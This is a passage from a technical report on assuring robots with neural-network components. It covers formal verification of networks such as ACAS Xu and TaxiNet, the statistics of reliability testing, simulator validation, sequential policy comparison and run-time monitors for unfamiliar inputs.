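These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y ≥ 0. For y to reach −1, z₁ would have to be 0 while z₂ is 1. But z₁ is 0 only when x₁ = 0, and z₂ is 1 only when x₁ = 1. The method treats the two units as if they could vary independently, although both depend on the same inputs.

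Cutting the region into pieces helps. If we treat x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₁ ≥ 0.5 separately, the same arithmetic gives y ≥ −0.5 in each half, and with 100 slices it gives y ≥ −0.01. Splitting on the ReLU unit works better here:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then z₂ = x₁ − x₂, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ < x₂, then z₂ = 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.

That completes the proof. If the developers also tried to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.5, the program would return the counterexample x₁ = x₂ = 1, where y = 2.

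Case splitting gets expensive in larger networks. Every unit that could be on either side of zero can double the number of cases, so 300 units can produce 2³⁰⁰ of them, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The leading tools therefore start with better bounds. They enclose each unit between straight lines, which preserves part of its dependence on the inputs. In the example, z₂ is never more than (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.5

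This tightens the bounds as much as halving the region would, without splitting it. The tools then split only where the bounds are still too loose.

### Reluplex and collision avoidance

Until 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks with 300 hidden units. The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft computers. A set of 45 networks could replace the table and take up less than three megabytes.

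Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Testers had already run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in an encounter they had not simulated.

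Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. It then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time, splitting a unit into cases only after correcting it five times. Often, only about a tenth of the units needed splitting. But the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

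The researchers checked ten properties. In two defined situations with another aircraft directly ahead, they proved that none of the 42 networks they checked would ever advise "clear of conflict". The program proved another property for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. It also found a fault in one network. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the network should have advised either "clear of conflict" or "weak left", but for some input it gave different advice. This confirmed a discrepancy, already seen in simulations, between the network and the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

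### The scale reached by 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on the same questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. Three tools answered all 186 questions about ACAS Xu within a limit of about two minutes per question, although some of those questions had once taken days. The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

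| Networks | Parameters | Questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 100 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 80.0 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 88.5 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 100 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool answered all 18 questions about the largest network, VGGNet16, but did poorly on transformers less than a thousandth of its size, because their internal calculations are harder to bound with straight lines. Many current vision-language-action models also use transformers, and the models on board Scout AI's machines are about 70 times larger than VGGNet16.

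The questions about images also cover very small changes. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the tools had to show that a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by around 0.00025 degrees. The winning tool answered 99 of the 100 questions. In their hardware tests, Cui and colleagues counted a camera twist of two degrees, about 8,000 times the rotation in the benchmark, as ordinary drift.

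Verification programs also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 955 wrong or unsupported answers from one unfinished tool, 94 from another, and one from the winner. Running a counterexample through the network can show that it is false, but a false proof is harder to detect. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while the winner proved only 123. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and this benchmark leaves out most cases with known counterexamples, so ACT's result could be a breakthrough or a bug. Rounding is another complication, because the proofs are about exact numbers that computers only approximate.

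The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check. This would help people trust unusual tools such as Vibecheck, which two researchers had an AI coding assistant write over two months. Vibecheck came second and received no penalties.

### Proof in a closed loop

The ACAS Xu proofs concern one piece of advice at a time. They do not establish that an aircraft which follows the advice will avoid a collision, because each turn changes what the network receives next. For that, engineers compute R_t, the robot's reachable set of states at each step t. In the notation used earlier for the closed loop,

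R_{t+1} = { g(s, π(h(s, v)), w) : s ∈ R_t, v ∈ V, w ∈ W }

R₀ contains all the permitted starting states, and V and W contain the sensor noise and disturbances that the engineers allow for. If no R_t includes an unsafe state, the robot cannot reach one. If R_{t+1} lies inside R_t, the robot can never leave R_t, so a calculation covering a few seconds can support a claim about all later times.

Computers can rarely work out exactly which states a robot can reach, so they compute larger sets that contain all of them. These sets don't leave out any unsafe state the robot can reach, but they may grow to include unsafe states it could never reach, so an alarm may be false.

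### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme worked on closed loops with learned components. One test case was TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for guiding an aircraft along the ground. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that the network estimates the aircraft's position relative to the centreline from a camera image, and identifies the camera and the network as the main difficulty for a proof. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), which tested TaxiNet in simulated 30-second runs, Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

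A Stanford team, with funding from NASA and the US National Science Foundation, produced the proof that later work uses as a baseline. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a taxiing network for a light aircraft moving at 5 metres a second. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, with the aircraft in different positions and pointing in different directions.
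2. They trained a second network, the generator, to produce such images. Its inputs are the distance p from the centreline, the heading error θ, and two further numbers for other variation, such as how much of a painted dash is visible.
3. They joined the generator to the taxiing network. The combined network has 4 inputs, while the taxiing network alone has 128, one for each pixel.
4. They divided the possible values of p and θ into 16,384 cells, and used a verification program to find the lowest and highest steering angle φ that the network could command in each cell.
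5. They calculated which cells the aircraft could enter next, using p′ = p + vΔt sin θ and θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ, where v is its speed, Δt the time step and L the distance between its front and back wheels.
6. They marked the cells beyond the runway's edge as unsafe, and then every cell from which the aircraft might reach an unsafe one.

The team proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position across its 20-metre width, provided that the heading error is reasonably small. If the aircraft starts within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it reaches an area near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. The result is inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably has no time to turn.

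These guarantees hold only for images that the generator can produce. The training images came from a simulator and showed 200 metres of one runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs, because the generator often produced flawed images at the extremes. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists further simplifications, such as basing the proof on grey images of 8 by 16 pixels instead of the original colour images of 200 by 360.

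DARPA's programme aimed for "continual assurance", in which engineers treat the safety claim made at design time as provisional, and check and update it while the system operates. It did not set out to deliver a vehicle with a complete proof of safety. DARPA describes the programme's product as a set of public design tools, which it lists on a web portal.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) addresses an emergency braking benchmark in which one network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a camera image and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. The paper describes this benchmark as still open. A supply vehicle that has to stop for a soldier poses the same problem, with rougher ground and more varied obstacles.

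### From "verified" to "safe"

A company that advertises a verified network invites its customers to reason like this:

1. The network meets its specification for every input in the assumed set.
2. The specification says what we mean by "safe".
3. The model of the vehicle and its sensors is accurate.
4. The environment stays within the assumed set.
5. Therefore, the robot is safe.

The conclusion follows if everything before it is true, but the proof establishes only the first statement.

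A specification can be too strict or too weak. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the developers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because the verification program reports success. "Stays on the runway" is a weaker requirement than Boeing's 1.5 metres. A proof that the supply vehicle keeps to a cleared lane would not protect a soldier standing in it.

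Proofs about vehicles rely on models that leave things out. The two equations in the taxiing proof do not account for wind, skidding or burst tyres. One competition benchmark was about the stability of a flying drone. The winner answered all 80 questions, but these were about a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion in two dimensions. If the real drone moves differently, the answers may not apply to it.

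Engineers can allow for a limited error by enlarging the reachable set at every step. Suppose the model is wrong by up to one centimetre per step, and the steering removes a tenth of the existing error each time. The total error then never exceeds ten centimetres, because at that point the steering removes as much as the model adds. Without correction, the error can reach six metres after a minute at ten steps a second, and the enlarged set will probably include the ditch. This method also requires a reliable figure for the largest error, which is difficult to obtain for mud or ice.

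The assumption about the environment is the weakest in war. Even if a proof reduces the failure chance δ to zero for conditions inside E, a commander may not know whether today's conditions belong to E. An enemy who knows the proof's assumptions can also try to create conditions outside E, for example by jamming satellite navigation if the proof holds only for position errors below two metres.

### Why perception is the hard case

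A mathematical proof about a neural network needs a precise definition of the inputs it covers. This is easy when the inputs are measurements such as distance and heading. A developer can specify, for example, that an approaching aircraft two kilometres away counts as a threat. To prove that the network behind a drone's camera never labels an ambulance as a military truck, however, the developer would have to define the set of all images of ambulances. That set includes white vans, olive-green lorries and pickup trucks with a cross taped to the door, seen from any angle, in snow or smoke, or half hidden behind a wall. Nobody can write that definition in terms of pixels, and a developer who could would hardly need a trained network, because the definition itself could be used to recognise ambulances.

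To prove properties of a network that takes runway images as input, Katz, Corso and colleagues would have needed to "define all images in pixel space that look like a runway". A runway is a relatively easy case because it is flat and has standard markings. Even so, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) write in *NNLander-VeriF* that a central challenge for proofs about landing is the lack of a mathematical model linking an aircraft's position to its camera image.

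Developers can use a generator in place of the missing definition, as in the taxiing proof. But a generator learns what ambulances look like from photographs, so the proof probably won't cover any kind of ambulance that is missing from those photographs.

They can also prove the easier claim that small changes to a particular photograph do not change its label. One of the competition's networks, trained to make such proofs easier, correctly labels 57% of a standard set of small pictures. For 35% of the pictures, verification also proves that the label stays correct under any change of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 in each pixel. Fog or a coat of mud changes an image far more than that. If the original label is wrong, the proof shows only that the network makes the same mistake after small changes.

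### Where proof earns its cost

The objections about images do not apply to a small controller whose inputs are a few measured quantities. Engineers can state the full range of distances and speeds that ACAS Xu should handle, and a proof can then rule out a given kind of bad advice everywhere in that range. Simulation cannot do this, because any number of simulated encounters leaves infinitely many points untested. The advice may still be wrong if a radar reports the wrong distance, but investigators will know to check the sensor data.

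A failed search for a proof is also useful because it can find counterexamples. One benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns robots and other machines whose state consists of two to six numbers. A network classifies some states as safe, and the tools must check, over the whole range of states, that these are safe and that the controller keeps the machine within them. The best tools settled all 12 cases and found counterexamples in six. For another benchmark, Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Seven tools settled all 62 questions about these networks and found 17 counterexamples. Developers can repair such faults before anyone flies the aircraft.

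Engineers can also design a robot so that less of its safety depends on perception, for instance by adding a small, verified backup controller that can take over from a learned one. Another option is a conditional proof, which might establish that the supply vehicle stays in the cleared lane as long as the camera network's estimate of its position is never wrong by more than 30 centimetres. The engineers then no longer have to define every image of a track, and an argument for the vehicle's safety can cite the proof together with its condition. They still have to test how often the error exceeds 30 centimetres on real ground.

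## What testing can and cannot show

When engineers cannot prove something about a learned component, they can run trials and count the failures. If the supply vehicle completes 300 test journeys safely, its failure rate is probably low but may not be zero. A vehicle that fails on average once in a thousand journeys has a 74% chance of passing the same test (0.999³⁰⁰).

### The rule of three

If each journey fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n journeys without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

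(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For n = 300, this upper limit is about 1%.

The 95% measures how reliable the test is, not how likely the vehicle is to have a failure rate below 1%. If the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty such tests would end without a failure. One failure in 300 journeys raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. Testers who discard each failed series and start again until they get 300 journeys without a failure will eventually pass almost any vehicle.

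To support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand journeys, the vehicle must complete about 3,000 journeys without a failure. At 20 km/h, an eight-kilometre journey takes 24 minutes, so ten vehicles driving ten hours a day could finish in 12 days. An army can therefore test for moderate reliability, provided that the trials resemble the missions, the trials are independent, and somebody notices every failure. If all 3,000 journeys use the same track in the same fortnight, they share their weather and most of their obstacles, so they provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials would.

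### Rare and catastrophic failures

Twelve days of driving would reveal little about failures that occur once in a million journeys. *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

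A real fleet will have some fatal crashes, which makes its safety harder to demonstrate. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, but estimating their rate to the same precision would still take about 125 million miles. Kalra and Paddock point out that a few million miles could show that the cars injure no more people than human drivers do, but only if the cars injured nobody during the test.

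Aviation engineers had reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer whose chance of failing on a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one computer would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 at once would take 114 years.

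Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. If she starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

A thousand hours of testing without a failure justify only even odds of another thousand without one. An observer who already had good reasons to trust the software can be more confident, but the test then adds little to that confidence. In one example, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to expect a million hours without failure must essentially have expected that before the test.

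Repairing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

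*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from the British defence laboratory Dstl, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is consistent with the older results, which concern extremely low failure rates. Military requirements are often less strict than civil ones because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, protection from an enemy tends to need sophisticated technology, while protection from the system's own faults calls for simple, conservative designs. An army might tolerate one failed delivery in a thousand journeys. It might want a drone to attack a hospital no more than once in a million missions, and showing this by trials alone would take three million missions without such an attack.

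### Snow that nobody tested

All these calculations assume that the tests and the missions come from the same distribution. Suppose the supply vehicle passes 300 trials on sand, but 10% of its missions will take place in snow, where nobody has tested it. The trials limit the failure rate on sand to about 1%. They set no limit in snow, where the vehicle might fail every time. The overall failure rate could therefore be as high as

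F = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

or about 11%. More trials on sand hardly help. Even a million of them would leave the upper limit at 10%.

Thirty trials in snow without a failure would help much more, because they would put an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate there and bring the overall limit below 2%. Testers should therefore spread their trials across the conditions instead of repeating trials in the convenient ones.

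Assuming that the vehicle always fails in snow may be too pessimistic. Engineers usually know something about how a change will affect a robot, and a vehicle with good tyres and working lidar will probably complete some journeys. But this judgement does not come from the 300 trials, and such judgements can be badly wrong. If the supply vehicle failed 75% of the time in snow, as the Air Force's missile detector did on unfamiliar data, its overall failure rate could still be about 8%.

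The 10% share of snow missions is itself a forecast. If the army sends the vehicles to Norway for the winter, nearly all their missions may be in snow.

### An opponent who looks for the weak condition

Suppose testers cover every condition in the right proportions. A vehicle operates in 20 equally common conditions, never fails in 19 of them, and fails 20% of the time in the other. Its average failure rate is 1%, and a large random test will measure that rate correctly. If an enemy discovers the weak condition and can create it on every mission, the failure rate becomes 20%.

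Against such an enemy, the relevant figure is the failure rate in the worst condition, max q(x), instead of the average, Σ p(x)q(x). This takes many more trials to establish, because success in one condition puts no limit on the failure rate in another. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% in all 20 conditions, testers need 300 trials without a failure in each, or 6,000 in total. Dividing the conditions more finely requires still more trials, and the enemy may use a condition that is not on the list.

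Real enemies have limits. They cannot choose when there is fog, they may not know why a vehicle failed, and some obstacles cost more to build than the vehicle is worth. The average test result may be a fair forecast for the first few weeks of use, but it becomes less reliable as the enemy watches more missions.

### Choosing and searching for test conditions

Nobody can test every input, so testers need a way to choose which ones to test. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate that a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 16,777,216⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different values, a number with more than 470,000 digits.

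Testers can cover the operating conditions systematically. Ten conditions, such as light, slope and dust, with three levels each give 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen trials can include every pair of levels at least once. Pairs are worth covering because two changes together can do more harm than their separate effects suggest, as the simulated robot arms showed. One trial per pair will find a failure that happens nearly every time, but will probably miss one that happens in 5% of attempts, or one that needs dust, low sun and a steep slope together.

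Researchers have also tried measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the test inputs activate, much as programmers measure the share of a program's code that their tests run. Ellis and colleagues report that later research found neuron coverage insufficient. A test set containing only pictures of sand can activate every unit without testing whether the network recognises anything in snow.

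A more promising approach is to search for failures in simulation. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which Ellis and colleagues describe, starts with a set of mission scenarios and a performance score for each. It uses the scores to choose further scenarios, concentrating on conditions where a small change is likely to turn success into failure. Its developers have used it on an autonomous surface vessel. For such a vessel, a search might vary the speed and angle of an approaching ship until it finds encounters that the vessel barely survives.

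Software can search a simulator for scenarios in which a robot fails. This is useful against an intelligent enemy, who will also look for weaknesses, because developers can repair those the software finds before the enemy finds them. The search does not measure a failure rate. If an unmanned boat collides in 400 of 1,000 scenarios, it will not necessarily collide on 40% of its missions, because the software deliberately selects difficult scenarios. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, since another method might have found one, and a simulator cannot reveal failures that depend on something it leaves out.

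### Checking a simulator against the field

A simulator can run millions of missions, but the results are useful only if they resemble what happens in the real world. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) warns of "performance flip", in which the controller that does best in simulation is not the one that does best on the real car. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that repeated simulator runs of the same scenario sometimes end differently, which makes the gap between simulation and reality harder to measure.

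*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) sets out a way to check a simulator before relying on it. In its worked example, testers run 500 scenarios on the road, chosen to represent normal use, and record 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%. They compare this with the simulator's rate, using a tolerance of two percentage points. The first simulator fails, but an improved version passes with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, a rate of 2.9%. The testers then run the improved version 50,000 times and get a rate of 2.83%, with a standard error of less than 0.1 percentage points.

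That precision applies to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are compatible with any true rate from about 2% to 5.4%, and more simulated runs add no road observations. A failure that occurs in 1% of real missions could also be absent from the simulator without pushing the difference past the tolerance of two percentage points.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines the two kinds of trial in a single estimate. Its method, SureSim, picks some test environments at random, runs the real robot in them and pairs each result with a simulated one. The pairs reveal how far the simulator is off on average, and the method corrects the large simulated sample accordingly. In simplified form,

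estimated success = (average over all N simulations) + (average of real minus simulated result over the n pairs)

For example, suppose the supply vehicle succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated journeys. In 50 journeys run both in the field and in simulation, the real vehicle succeeds 40 times and the simulated one 44 times. The correction is −8 percentage points, so the estimate is 82%. If the two disagreed on only four journeys, the margin of error is about 7.5 points, compared with 11 for the 50 real journeys alone. The simulator therefore improves precision about as much as doubling the number of real journeys would. If it predicted individual journeys badly, it would add nothing. Even with a good simulator, the paired journeys would have to include snow for the estimate to cover snowy conditions.

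### Comparing policies in few trials

Often an army has a narrower question, such as whether a software update is better than the version it replaces. Robotics laboratories make the same kind of comparison, typically with only 10 to 60 trials of each policy. Checking the results after every trial and stopping once the new policy seems better makes a conventional statistical test unreliable, because each check is another chance to mistake a lucky streak for an improvement.

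Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the results during the trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP. Before the trials begin, a program computes whether to stop or continue for every possible pair of success counts. These rules keep the total chance of wrongly preferring a policy below a set limit, usually 5%.

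The number of trials needed depends on how much the success rates differ. When a robot that wiped up spills was given an unfamiliar mug and towel, its success rate fell from 80% to 28%. The sequential test STEP detected this drop after 8 to 13 trials in each condition, depending on the maximum number the researchers had allowed. In another task, two policies with success rates of 68% and 76% could not be told apart after 100 trials each. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

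STEP counts only success and failure. N-SCORE, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced, also uses partial credit. Each policy gets a score r between 0 and 1 for how much of the task it completes. A running total X starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the tester updates it:

X_new = X_old × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old policy's, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets before each pair of trials. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. The tester can therefore stop when X reaches 20 and declare the new policy better with 95% confidence. If the new policy scores 0.9 and the old one 0.4 every time, and ξ stays at 0.5, X grows by a quarter per pair and passes 20 after 14 pairs. Testing with partial credit took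 about 70% fewer trials than fixed batches in simulation and about 45% fewer on physical robots.

These tests could quickly show an army that a vehicle does much worse in snow than on sand. They are less suited to detecting rare failures. In a simulated stacking task, STEP needed 225 trials per policy, at a stricter error limit of 1%, to distinguish a success rate of 0% from one of 3%. Distinguishing failure rates of 0% and 3% is just as hard, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% would take thousands of trials. Both methods also assume independent trials from a fixed distribution, an assumption that will not hold against an enemy. A policy can also be better than its predecessor but still not safe enough to use.

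### Systems that keep learning

Ellis and colleagues point out that a model that keeps learning can later give a different output for the same input. If 200 supply vehicles pass their trials and then each learn from their own journeys, the army soon has 200 different policies that no one has tested.

An army cannot assume that the changes are improvements, though they may well be. A vehicle that learns to cross snow may get worse at avoiding people on sand. Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, warns in *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (Homeland Security Newswire, 2026) that enemies can also use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort the data a weapon learns from. She argues that certification shows only that a system met certain requirements at one point in time.

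Areej proposes clear limits on where and when adaptive systems may operate, continuous monitoring, and reliable ways to intervene, switch them off or reassess them when their behaviour changes. Ilachinski earlier proposed periodic recertification. Neither specifies how large a change should trigger a retest or how many trials it should include. These details determine whether retesting is practical. If every new version needs 3,000 clean journeys and the software changes weekly, the ten test vehicles from the earlier example cannot keep up.

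A workable compromise is to let vehicles record data in the field but not change their own software. Developers train a new version on the recordings, freeze it, and test it before sending it to every vehicle. They can compare it with the old version using a sequential test and concentrate the other trials on whatever the update was meant to change. This takes less testing than starting again, but it assumes the old evidence still applies to the new version. For ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two products are, so testers could not calculate how much of the old evidence to keep. This is even harder to judge for a retrained network, because retraining can alter its behaviour in situations very different from those that prompted the update.

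### Early use as a source of evidence

Some of the evidence that testers want can be gathered only in the field, which is the main argument for sending robots into service early and learning from the results. Anduril, for instance, says it corrected in its Ghost X the faults that jamming in Ukraine had exposed. The rule of three requires trials that are representative of real missions, and no test range reproduces an enemy's latest jammers or the obstacles he will build next month. If he changes his methods every few weeks, a year-long test programme will produce good evidence about conditions that no longer exist.

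Delay can also lead to deaths. While testers examine the supply vehicle, soldiers drive the trucks under attack from enemy drones. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot may reduce the risk because the human work it replaces often goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock expect some uncertainty about self-driving cars to remain whatever the testing method, and recommend regulations that can change with the technology.

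One argument for testing military robots before deployment is that soldiers may gain from a robot that is good enough on average, but the people living near its targets bear much of the risk and have not agreed to it. Another is that field evidence of the rarest and worst failures comes only after an accident.

Combat data are also less informative than they seem. If an army launches 300 one-way drones, confirms 100 correct hits and never learns the outcome of the other 200, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 67%. Even when a miss is confirmed, its cause can seldom be determined, because the drone has exploded. If the enemy changes methods every few weeks, combat data go out of date as quickly as test data.

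The case for early use is therefore much stronger for some robots than for others. A supply vehicle on a closed desert route carries a recorder, usually comes back and endangers few civilians. The army using it can start with a small number of missions and increase them as the record grows. After 300 clean missions, the formula for even odds gives a 91% chance that the next 30 will also be clean, if conditions stay the same. An attack drone over a town may send back no data, and its mistakes can kill people who had no say in its use. Its developers would learn less from early use and put bystanders at greater risk, so they have to find most of its faults before it flies there.

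## Recognising unfamiliar conditions during operation

Developers cannot test a robot in every situation it will meet, so they often add a run-time monitor, which is software that checks during operation whether a learned component is still reliable. Most monitors give each input a score that should be higher for less familiar inputs, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Developers decide separately what the robot should do after an alarm, such as switch to a simpler controller.

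An input can be unfamiliar for several reasons, which Hodge and colleagues illustrate with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operating conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training images may include too few examples of it. The network may also fail to learn a sign even from adequate data. A monitor that compares inputs with the training data has a good chance of flagging the Chinese sign but will probably treat the badly learned one as familiar.

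### Confidence and calibration

The cheapest score comes from the network itself. A classifier calculates a number z_k for each label k and converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The network's confidence is the largest share. If the numbers for "track", "rock" and "ditch" are 4, 1 and 0, its confidence in "track" is 94%. A simple monitor raises an alarm when confidence falls below a set level, such as 80%.

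A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Developers can correct an overconfident network by dividing every z_k by a constant T. They choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled images not used in training. With T = 2, the confidence in "track" drops to 74%.

A value of T that suits desert images may not suit snow. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that classifiers are often confidently wrong on out-of-distribution inputs. The Air Force's missile detector, for example, had 90% confidence but 25% accuracy.

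A robot policy's confidence has also been a weak signal of failure. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in vision-language-action models, measured how often a failed run received a higher failure score than a successful one. On tasks new to the detectors, scores based on the policy's own output probabilities achieved 54 to 62%, compared with 50% for random scores.

### Disagreement among networks

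Developers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, and use the spread of their answers as the score:

s(x) = (1/M) Σ_m (f_m(x) − f̄(x))²

Here f_m(x) is the output of network m, f̄(x) is the average output, and M is the number of networks. For example, if five networks estimate the grip of the ground ahead, their estimates might be 0.61, 0.60, 0.62, 0.59 and 0.61 on sand, and 0.20, 0.70, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.60 on a frozen lake. The standard deviation, which is the square root of s, rises from 0.01 to 0.18. The ensemble estimates the epistemic part of the uncertainty, unless the networks all have the same error.

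Five networks need five times the computing, which is a lot for a small drone. A method that needs less computing draws several actions from one policy and measures how much they differ. In *SAFE*'s simulations, this achieved about 71% on unfamiliar tasks, but drawing ten actions instead of one slowed two policies by factors of 1.5 and 2.2. The actions can also differ widely when nothing is wrong, for example when a vehicle can pass a boulder on either side.

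Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested a method that needs only two networks. One has random parameters that never change. The other learns to reproduce the first network's outputs on data from successful runs. Their outputs should agree on inputs similar to that data but may differ on other inputs, where the second network was not trained to match the first. The method scores each input by the size of this difference.

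### Distance and reconstruction error

A monitor can also measure how far an input is from the training data. Distances between raw pixels are not very useful, because driving one metre forward changes nearly every pixel. Developers therefore use the network's internal activations, a list of numbers e that describes the image in terms the network has learned. One common distance is

d² = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)

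where μ is the average of the training activations and Σ is the matrix that describes how they vary together. The formula counts a deviation as large if the training data rarely varied in that direction. Another option is the average distance to the nearest few training examples.

In *SAFE*'s tests, the best of these methods compared each input with both successful and failed runs. It scored 81% on familiar tasks and 74% on unfamiliar ones. However, the activations may not capture important differences between conditions. If a network never had to distinguish ice from wet tarmac, it may produce nearly the same activations for both, and the distance will be small.

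The reconstruction error method uses a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. A network trained only on desert images should rebuild desert well and snow badly, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt image serves as the unfamiliarity score. However, some unfamiliar images are easy to rebuild. In thick fog, a camera produces an almost uniform grey image, which may have a low error even though the road is not visible.

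### Thresholds from conformal prediction

None of these scores comes with a natural threshold. Conformal prediction is a way of setting one that limits false alarms. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Complete n successful journeys and record the highest score in each.
2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, such as 5%.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest, and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.

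With 99 journeys and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If the next successful journey resembles the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. Only five of these are above the threshold, so

P(alarm on a new successful journey) ≤ α

The guarantee holds for any score, however poor, but it covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm would also satisfy it, so the guarantee gives no assurance about how many failures a monitor will catch.

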